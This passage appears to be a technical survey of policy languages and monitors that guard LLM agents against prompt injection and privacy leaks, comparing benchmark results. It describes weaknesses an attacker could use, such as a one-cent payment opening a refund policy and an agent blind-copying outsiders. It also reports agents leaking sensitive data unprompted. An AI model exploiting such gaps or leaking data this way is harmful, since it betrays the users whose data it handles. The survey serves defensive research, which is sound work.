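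An "allow" or "deny" verdict also cannot adjust how much detail the agent shares. The clinic's form might ask only whether the patient has a chronic illness, but the label lets the agent send the whole file. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) address this in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* by rewriting personal data before the agent sees it. For a travel booking, a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and a list of medications becomes "has a food allergy". The rewriting rules come from example conversations in each domain, not from the user's request. Together with a second filter for incoming messages, this reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84% to 10%. To express such rules, a policy language would need a way to specify how to change the data, and none of the languages in the table has one.

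Recipients can also deduce a protected fact by combining harmless details with what they already know. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) address this by having a model simulate what each recipient could infer from a planned message. They argue that no predefined rule or policy can cover every combination of context and scenario. This is a serious objection to policies written in advance, but their alternative relies on the model's reasoning instead of software enforcement.

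Language models can list a task's flows in five-part form. *PrivacyChecker*, a method from *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), asks the agent to do this and to judge each flow before it acts. With it, GPT-4o leaked information in 8.32% of 493 test cases, down from 33.06%. DeepSeek-R1 still had 36 leaks. The model had wrongly approved the flow in 18 of them, overlooked it in 3, and judged it correctly but leaked the information anyway in 11. The researchers attributed the other four to scoring errors. A monitor that enforced the model's own judgements might have prevented the 11 leaks if it could recognise the data in the agent's message, but it could not have prevented the 18 that followed wrong approvals.

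Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that research on language models applies contextual integrity too superficially. Eight of the nine works they reviewed replaced the theory's definition of privacy with something narrower, such as keeping sensitive data from leaking, sharing as little as possible or obeying the law. A flow can be legal and still violate a norm, as when somebody photographs a stranger on a train. The two also object that these works treat a context as the details of one task, whereas Nissenbaum means a sphere of social life, such as health care, with its own roles and values. Once a flow has been identified, the theory requires comparing it with established norms and, if it breaks one, assessing whether the change is ethically justified.

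The criticism applies to the table above, which only identifies a flow. It also applies to compiling user requests into policies in general, because the information is not always about the user. In the to-do request, notes.md might mention a colleague's illness. If the user asks the agent to send Alice a summary, a policy can match that instruction exactly and still allow a flow that the colleague would have good reason to resent.

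### Which plans can be fixed in advance

The to-do request raises a separate difficulty, because the generator can't know the tasks before the agent reads the list. Costa and colleagues give a definition that separates such requests from the others. A task is data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer solve it whatever the stored data contains. If D is the set of possible states of that data and solutions(d) the set of sequences that solve the task in state d, the condition is:

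```
the intersection of solutions(d), over all d in D, is not empty
```

The sequence of tool calls can refer to earlier results by variable name, so the agent can forward the top three emails to Slack without reading them. The plan is still fixed if the user wants the emails summarised first, but an isolated model has to read them. Creating a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request is data dependent, because the right calls differ between inboxes.

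Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and reported percentages for each suite. Multiplied by the suite sizes, these give the following counts.

| Suite | Plan fixed in advance | Plan fixed if an isolated model reads the data | Plan depends on the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 | 40 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 | 21 |
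| All | 26 (27%) | 51 (53%) | 20 (21%) | 97 |

Their appendix also lists the individual tasks, with three surplus entries that the percentages don't include.

For 77 of the 97 tasks, a generator could in principle determine the sequence of calls before the agent reads anything. Under the rules Costa and colleagues tested, FIDES should ideally complete all 77 (79%). With o1, it completed 61%.

Some of the 20 data-dependent tasks are harder to plan for than others. If a task depends on whether an email requests a meeting, a program can handle both cases with an "if" statement. But a program written in advance cannot cover a task whose instructions are in a file the agent has yet to read, as in many of the banking tasks and the to-do request.

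Task completion is an unreliable guide to what a planner can express. One version of FIDES hides all untrusted data from the agent and has no isolated model to read it, so by the classification it should complete none of the travel tasks. It completed 43% of them with GPT-4o and 2% with o1. Costa and colleagues found that the agent sometimes guessed correctly, for example by recommending a highly rated hotel without seeing any ratings. In other tasks the right outcome was to do nothing, so an agent that got stuck passed.

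### How often a request limits a flow

FIDES classifies tasks by how they can be planned, so its classification does not measure how many users care where their data goes. For example, a request to summarise an email and post the result has a fixed plan whether the email contains a lunch menu or a diagnosis.

Benchmarks for agent privacy provide some evidence on this second question. Staab and colleagues built PrivacyBench to test PrivacyFlow, using language models to generate its 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. Each sensitive fact comes with a set of people who may know it, much like a reader label in FIDES. But the agent doesn't see these sets, and the emails and notes carry no marks such as "confidential", so the agent has to infer the limits from the social situation. For such tasks, a policy generator that reads only the request would often have no stated limit to translate.

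In a pilot study, Staab and colleagues ran an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, through 39 sequences of tasks. The agent had 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and in 67 of these steps it also completed the user's task. When asked to share volunteers' details with a food bank's coordinator, the agent included a history of addiction recovery. No attacker was involved. In the full benchmark, six agents without a special defence got through only 13.0% to 52.9% of the sequences without a privacy failure.

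These results suggest that unstated limits matter in office and family tasks like those in the benchmark. They can't show how common such limits are, because the designers placed several protected facts in every sequence.

Abdelnabi and colleagues cite research on smart home assistants, which found that people's privacy expectations depend heavily on who receives the information and how sensitive it is. This supports recording the recipient and the type of information, the two parts of a flow that labels hold best. However, people may have strong expectations without stating them in a request. To estimate how often a policy generator would have a flow limit to translate, researchers would need to count how many requests in a real sample name who may or may not receive something. They would have to count unstated limits separately, for example by asking the same users afterwards which recipients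 they would have refused.

### The four requests in each language

A language may be able to express a rule that a generator is unlikely to write. In the Sapien policy for the refund request, for example, a generator could close the gap that the one-cent payment exploits by writing a separate alternative for each payment:

```
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sender_1), amount=PREDICATE(amount_1))
+ send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sender_2), amount=PREDICATE(amount_2))
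+ send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sender_3), amount=PREDICATE(amount_3))
```

Here sender_1 and amount_1 check a call against the first incoming payment, and so on for later payments. A call must match both parts of one alternative, so the attacker can receive only the cent they sent. The policy covers only as many payments as the generator wrote alternatives for, whereas one rule in Cedar or Rego covers them all.

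The table below gives a verdict on each request in each policy language. "Captured" means the policy can permit the calls the request needs and block calls that clearly don't serve it. "Over-restriction" means a safe policy exists but blocks legitimate ways of doing the task. The verdicts don't cover the content of summaries and messages, which call rules can't check reliably. The verdicts for labels assume the generator can set the permitted readers and restricted data stays in variables.

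| Request | Allowlist with arguments | Cedar or Rego | Sapien | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox: "Summarise my inbox." | **Captured.** One rule permits reading the inbox. | **Captured.** The same rule works. | **Captured.** The policy permits only calls that read the inbox. | **Not captured.** The rules stop planted instructions from causing a deletion, but not an unprompted one. |
| Refund: "Refund the person who sent me money last week." | **Not captured.** Conditions cannot refer to last week's payments, so the user has to approve the recipient. | **Captured** if the monitor supplies the payments and removes each one after its refund. | **Captured** up to a fixed number of payments, with one alternative for each. | **Not captured.** A label can show that a name came from the bank's records, but not from which payment. |
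| Medical: "Find the clinic's intake form online and fill it in from my medical file; nobody but the clinic may see what is in the file." | **Over-restriction.** The policy must fix the search text and the websites in advance. | **Captured** if the monitor tracks labels and supplies them, with the same remaining leak as labels. | **Over-restriction.** The agent may not search after it has opened the file. | **Captured** for the data that the agent sends, but the choice of calls can still leak a little. |
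| To-do: "Do the tasks on my to-do list." | **Not captured.** The tasks are unknown when the generator writes the policy, so each new kind needs approval. | **Not captured.** The rules would need the tasks as structured facts, but the list is free text. | **Captured** by a deferred sub-policy, if only the user can edit the list. | **Not captured.** An untrusted list blocks the tasks, and a trusted one also permits consequential calls that aren't on it. |

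## How reliably language models translate a request into each kind of policy

The verdicts in the last table assume that the generator makes no mistakes. Most scores for generated Cedar and Rego measure how well a model translates an organisation's written requirements, which name roles, actions and conditions. Somebody can also check a rule generated from them before thousands of decisions rely on it. A user's request, however, is usually one sentence that leaves out most of the steps. The policy generated from it applies to a single task, so nobody is likely to review it, though any mistake in it stops applying when the task ends.

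### What the generator has to get right

To write an allowlist of tool names, the generator must predict which tools the task needs, including tools the user never mentions. For example, "Refund the person who sent me money last week" requires reading transactions, though the user doesn't ask for that. If the policy also sets conditions on arguments, the generator must supply the right values in the right format. The Sapien policy, for example, had the wrong hotel name.

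To write a policy in Cedar or Rego, the generator must use the facts the monitor supplies, refer to them by the right names and combine the conditions correctly. A Sapien policy depends on the order and number of calls, and on which field of an earlier result must match which argument.

To write information-flow labels, a model has to recognise that a piece of data is sensitive, decide who may read it and match a name such as "the clinic" to an address. It doesn't have to foresee the steps of the task. A model could plan a task perfectly and still write the wrong labels, so success with one kind of policy is weak evidence of success with another.

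### Choosing tools and ready-made constraints

Cardei and colleagues tested how well models choose policies for CoDA, their defence for diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly instead of adding one word at a time. At each revision, CoDA suppresses text that would form a forbidden tool name or argument.

The policy generator only lists the permitted tools and switches on constraints that the researchers have already programmed. It doesn't write any argument values, because CoDA's code takes them from the user's request or, in some suites, from the results of approved tools.

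One AgentDojo task gives the agent an account number and asks it to refund what the account holder sent. Claude Opus 5 permitted two tools, one for reading recent transactions and one for sending money, and switched on the argument constraint, which fixed the recipient to that account number. In its written justification, the model mentioned returning the same amount, but CoDA discards the justification, and the banking constraint covers recipients and passwords but not amounts.

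The example refund request is harder because it contains no account number. When CoDA cannot find a permitted value for a banking argument, its constraint on that argument has no effect. The same choices would let a hijacked agent handling the refund request pay anyone.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each chose a policy for each of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. The models received the request, the tool descriptions and the definitions of the constraints, and had one attempt. The researchers compared these policies with "oracle" policies, which started as model drafts and went through several rounds of revision with human checks.

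The table gives results for the agent model DiffusionGemma. The fixed attacks come from AgentDojo. In the adaptive attacks, a search program rewrote the injection up to 100 times per scenario, using feedback from the defended agent.

| Suite | Utility, fixed attacks: oracle | Utility, fixed attacks: model-chosen | Attack success, adaptive: no policy | Attack success, adaptive: oracle | Attack success, adaptive: model-chosen |
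|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 57.3% | 43.3–43.5% | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 55.9% | 55.3–57.3% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 74.7% | 69.6–74.7% | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Banking | 44.6% | 55.3–55.9% | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% |

The model-chosen policies were too strict for Slack, where they lowered utility by about 14 points without improving security. For banking they were too loose, so the agent completed more tasks than with the oracle policies but also carried out some attacks.

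Cardei and colleagues do not count the types of error, but the constraints suggest some causes. In banking, the argument constraint has nothing to enforce if the agent must get the payee from a file or a tool's result. For Slack, the generator must choose between two rules about web pages. The stricter rule permits only addresses in the user's request and blocks all pages if there are none. The other also accepts links from messages the agent was allowed to read. A task that depends on a link in a message would fail under the stricter rule.

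The model-chosen banking policies let through only 1.3% to 1.5% of the fixed attacks, so a test limited to AgentDojo's standard injections would have missed most of the policies' looseness. With a second agent model, LLaDA-2 Mini, adaptive attacks on banking got through at a similar rate, 8.3% to 13.9%.

The researchers revised some of the oracle policies after seeing test results, so these policies don't show what a person would write unaided. Utility also depends on how the policies are enforced. When CoDA applied the same oracle policies only at the last revision, utility on Slack fell from 57.3% to 19.9%.

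Choosing a policy took five to nine seconds on average and cost between one and four cents. Sapien's generator takes much longer, but it has to write a program.

### Rules about how data may be derived

Data Flow Control (DFC) is a policy language whose rules specify which data a result may come from. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, illustrates it with an agent that turns receipts into tax deductions. US law lets taxpayers deduct only 50% of a meal. Access control cannot enforce this limit, because the agent needs to read every receipt. A check on the expenses table alone cannot enforce it either, because that table doesn't record which receipts were for meals.

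A DFC rule specifies a source table, a destination table (the "sink"), a condition that links their rows, and what happens after a violation. The rule for meals compares each new expense with the receipt it came from. Another rule requires every expense to come from a real receipt, so the agent cannot invent one.

Rules can also restrict how data is combined. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a public report that must leave out any figure based on fewer than three people. FIDES's labels cannot express this rule, because a total over many private records would be at least as restricted as each record.

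*Environment Steering* applies DFC to agents by giving every tool one table for its inputs and another for its results. A proposed call counts as a new row in the input table, and software checks the rules before the call runs. With illustrative table and column names, the refund rule could be:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED ListTransactionsOutput T
SINK SendMoneyInput S
CONSTRAINT T.incoming AND in_last_week(T.date)
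  AND T.sender = S.recipient AND T.amount = S.amount
ON FAIL RETRY('Refund only a payment received last week')
```

The recipient and the amount must match the same transaction, so this rule avoids the one-cent gap in the Sapien and ToolFence policies. It would still allow the same refund twice. `SOURCE REQUIRED` requires the payment to be based on a row the agent has read. `RETRY` blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

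### Generating flow rules from a few examples

For AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, a model first extracts facts from the request into a one-row table. For a request to buy a smart watch, the facts include the action, the product and the buyer. The table also contains a destination that matches no real account.

Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the rules from the request's facts, the tool tables, a description of DFC and 6 to 12 worked examples per benchmark. The researchers made these examples by generating policies for ten tasks and correcting them by hand. Buying a watch requires no bank transfer, so the generator should block all transfers by requiring the recipient to equal the impossible destination.

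The instructions to the generator contain many prohibitions that read like corrections of earlier mistakes. The generator must not tie a search term to the wording of the request, because an agent needs to try several searches. It must not restrict local file paths as though they were destinations. It must not restrict an email's copied or blind-copied recipients, because a rule on those fields fails to compile and then blocks every email. This last prohibition weakens security, because a hijacked agent could blind-copy an outsider on an otherwise permitted email unless another check caught it.

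The instructions would be a poor fit for the medical request. They treat searching as harmless and tell the generator to write no rule for it, which makes sense for the shopping tasks, where a search only looks through a shop's products. They also leave web visits unrestricted if the request names no address, and the medical request names none. A generator that followed them would let the agent put the diagnosis into a search query or the address of a web page.

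The researchers checked the generated policies by hand against the tasks and the benchmarks' requirements. They acknowledge that some may still be too strict, too permissive, irrelevant or missing, but they don't report how many. They also say automatic policy generation was not their focus.

Agents with these policies still did well. With the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, the agent completed 61% of tasks on AgentDyn and no attack succeeded. None of the nine other defences compared, including Progent and CaMeL, combined high utility with a low attack success rate. On AgentDojo's workspace suite, averaged over five open-weight models, utility rose by 12.7 percentage points and the attack success rate fell by 23.7 points. Kimi K2.5 was the exception. It completed nearly every task without a defence, and the policies reduced its utility by blocking safe actions.

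However, the gain in utility depended on the feedback the agent received after a violation. On AgentDyn, utility rose by 6.5 points when the agent received an explanation specific to the violation, fell by 10.5 points when it received a generic refusal, and fell by 36.2 points when the first violation ended the task. In most runs, the agent must therefore have broken a rule before finishing, either because an injection had misled it or because the rule was too strict.

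The attack figures also depend on more than how well the model translates the request. Some AgentDyn documents contain both information the task needs and a planted instruction, so tracing a value to such a document doesn't show that the value is safe. For these documents, the system uses a language model to look for injected instructions in the text.

DAPLab also tested whether models could check a flow rule themselves. It gave GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model the meal rule, database queries and their results. Each setting had ten queries, half of which broke the rule. Neither model exceeded 50% accuracy, and GPT-5.5 rejected every query. The test was small, but it is a reason to leave the checking to software even when a model writes the rule.

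### Revising a policy against known tasks

ActGov generates a bundle of policies for a set of tasks and tools, then combines it at run time with permissions derived from the user's request. It therefore falls between translating an organisation's rules and translating a single request.

According to *ActGov*, the generator works from tool specifications, records of harmless tasks, and attacks that succeeded against earlier versions. It writes rules based on a fixed set of facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source or whether an approval is pending. Its instructions forbid exceptions for individual test tasks. It may use evidence from attacks to remove permissions but never to add them.

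After each revision, an SMT solver looks for a combination of facts that would violate a predefined security condition, and any it finds goes back to the generator. As with Cedar, the proof covers only the conditions somebody wrote down. It also assumes the facts are correct, although a language model supplies some of them at run time, including where an argument came from.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 revised the policies over ten rounds with human review. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 8.6% to 0.7%, but it also reduced utility without attacks from 76.7% to 60.0%. Progent's utility was 21.7%. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against ActGov and 0.8% succeeded against Progent, but Progent had higher utility (81.6%, compared with 75.5% for ActGov).

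The AgentDyn result probably overstates how well the policies would handle new requests. The researchers split pairs of tasks and attacks into training and test sets, which allows the same user task to appear in both. The reported utilities are fractions of 60, the total number of user tasks in AgentDyn, so the generator had probably seen the same tasks during training.

The researchers also tried generating policies without human review, using half of the training data and five rounds. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7% with each of three generators. Utility was 53.3% when DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the policies, but only 28.3% to 31.7% with Qwen3.6-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5, because their policies were too strict.

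Moving a policy to another benchmark had a larger effect. Policies developed on AgentDojo let the agent complete 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, and policies developed on AgentDyn let it complete 22.4% of AgentDojo's. No attack succeeded in either case. The policies blocked too much on unfamiliar tasks, which is safer than blocking too little but leaves users with an agent that fails at most of those tasks.

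### Labels assigned by a model

Most of the evidence about labels concerns tools and documents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, which labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how much harm it could cause (its "sensitivity"), whether its output is personal, and whether that output may contain malicious text. The researchers measured agreement between labels from OpenAI's o1 and those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.95 overall and 0.77 for sensitivity.

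Labelling a tool is easier than labelling the data a user cares about. A file-reading tool would have the same label whether it opened a medical file or a shopping list. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, so if a tool's output is wrongly marked as general, rules about personal data don't apply to it.

Thornton and colleagues tested document labeling by replacing the human who labels clinic records with a language model, leaving the rest of their system unchanged. They ran seven model configurations on 88,200 access decisions. The models usually chose the right sensitivity level but often got the permitted roles wrong. The researchers warn that most correct decisions are denials, so a system can score well by denying access even when its labels are wrong. For the medical request, a wrong list of readers could stop the agent from sending the form to the clinic.

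No published test appears to measure how often a model turns a phrase such as "nobody but the clinic" into the right set of readers. The Columbia experiments come closest, but they measure how the agent behaves under rules that people had checked.

Several systems limit the damage from bad labels. In APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, an approved procedure can later label data from an unlabelled tool. The developer limits in advance how far the label can be relaxed, so a mistaken classifier cannot go beyond that limit. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that tools declare labels through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool could label its output as possibly containing personal data, and the agent would then ask for confirmation.

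Other designs use a model only when fixed rules don't cover a case. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes Conleash, which recognises familiar tools by fixed patterns and uses a language model to determine what unfamiliar ones do. It tracks the sensitivity of data separately from the tool, so it can block an ordinary download command from uploading a private key. *AgentArmor* (2025) assigns labels based on a tool's source and scans data for sensitive content, including data from tools that first appear while the agent is running.

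The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some designs rely on end users to say which tools or agents they trust, and describes this as a strong assumption.

### The evidence for each target

The table collects the results on translation, including those from earlier sections.

| Target and study | Input | Generator | Measure | Result | Usual error |
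|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names, Tiffany and colleagues | One user request | Four models, including Claude Opus 5 | Attacks blocked if the agent is fully hijacked | 82.7–86.8% on AgentDojo; 22.5–35.0% on 20 Toolathlon tasks | A needed tool is missing, or a permitted tool is unrestricted |
| Arguments, Shi and colleagues | One user request, with updates | GPT-4o | Attack success on AgentDojo | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Little restriction when details are unknown |
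| Limits on a request, Zhu and Wang | One user request | Three open-weight models | Correct fields | Kind of action 73–85%; resource limits 18–58% | Missing or weak limits |
| Tools and ready-made constraints, Cardei and colleagues | One user request | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive attack success in the banking suite | 9.0–12.5%, against 0% for oracle policies | Too tight for Slack, too loose for banking |
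| Cedar, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers | One written requirement | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | Policies passing every solver check | 33.6% and 30.7% | Valid rules with the wrong scope |
| Rego, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | One written statement | An unspecified Claude model, in a pipeline | Policies passing generated tests | 50.3% | Lost qualifiers |
| Sequences with Python checks, Tiffany and colleagues | One user request | The same four models as for tool names | Attacks blocked if the agent is fully hijacked | 93.2–95.2% on AgentDojo; 62.5–85.0% on 20 Toolathlon tasks | Unrestricted text, or values that are too exact |
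| Flow rules, *Environment Steering* | One user request and corrected examples | Claude Opus 4.8, with a manual check | Utility and attack success on AgentDyn | 61% and 0% with Qwen3 235B | Too strict, too loose or missing; not counted |
| Policy bundle, *ActGov* | Known tasks and attacks | Three models, without review | Utility and attack success on AgentDyn | 28.3–53.3% and at most 0.7% | Blocks legitimate work |
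| Labels on tools, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* | Tools | o1 | Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.95 overall; 0.77 for sensitivity | Misjudged sensitivity |
| Labels on documents, Thornton and colleagues | Clinic documents | Seven model configurations | Correct fields | Sensitivity 78–86%; roles as low as 23% | Wrong list of readers |
| Reader labels from a user's request | One user request | None tested | None | No result found | Unknown |

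Only the two rows from Tiffany and colleagues are directly comparable, because the models, tasks and security test were the same. The ActGov and DFC studies each ran Progent on their own tests, but the policies they compared had different amounts of human help.

The other rows cannot be ranked against each other. The Cedar and Rego studies started from written rules and checked the results in different ways. Progent's 1.0% is an ordinary attack success rate, while Sapien's figures are for the worst case. The figures for limits and labels measure whether a model filled in part of a policy correctly. Even two utility figures on AgentDyn can differ because of the agent's model or how the agent learns about a refusal.

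### Does a familiar language help?

Sapien's results may be because language models write Python better than specialised policy languages, having seen far more of it. This is plausible for small models, since Qwen3.5-9B wrote valid Cedar for fewer than half of the requirements before training and for almost all of them afterwards.

Syntax is not the main obstacle for frontier models. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time, but fewer than a third of its policies passed every check. Errors also occurred in familiar formats. In the CoDA test, the generator only had to fill in a short JSON form, but its banking policies still let attacks through. Sapien's Python policies had misspelt parameters and names that didn't match the database.

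A model wrote useful policies in DFC, a new language that models have had little chance to learn. But its instructions included many lines on syntax, and people corrected the examples and checked the output, so the result doesn't show how often the model's first draft was right. To isolate the effect of the policy language, a study would have to give one model the same requests and facts, ask for the same rule in Python, Cedar and DFC, and compare the results with a single reference.

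### Do coarse policies leave less room for error?

The evidence better supports a different explanation, that coarse policies are easier to get right but force all-or-nothing choices. Zhu and Wang's models identified the kind of action much more often than its limits, although both came from the same requests. Thornton and colleagues similarly found that models were better at choosing one sensitivity level than at listing the permitted roles.

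Coarse choices also gave more consistent results. On CoDA's Slack tasks under fixed attacks, utility differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point across the three generators. But all three were about 14 points below the oracle policies, so agreement between models doesn't show that they are right.

A finer policy can contain more mistakes than a coarser one and still be safer, provided that most of its extra conditions are right. On AgentDojo, the allowlist of tool names interfered slightly less with ordinary tasks than Sapien did, as one would expect if it had fewer conditions to get wrong. But on Toolathlon, even a perfect allowlist would have let most attacks through, and Sapien did better despite its errors.
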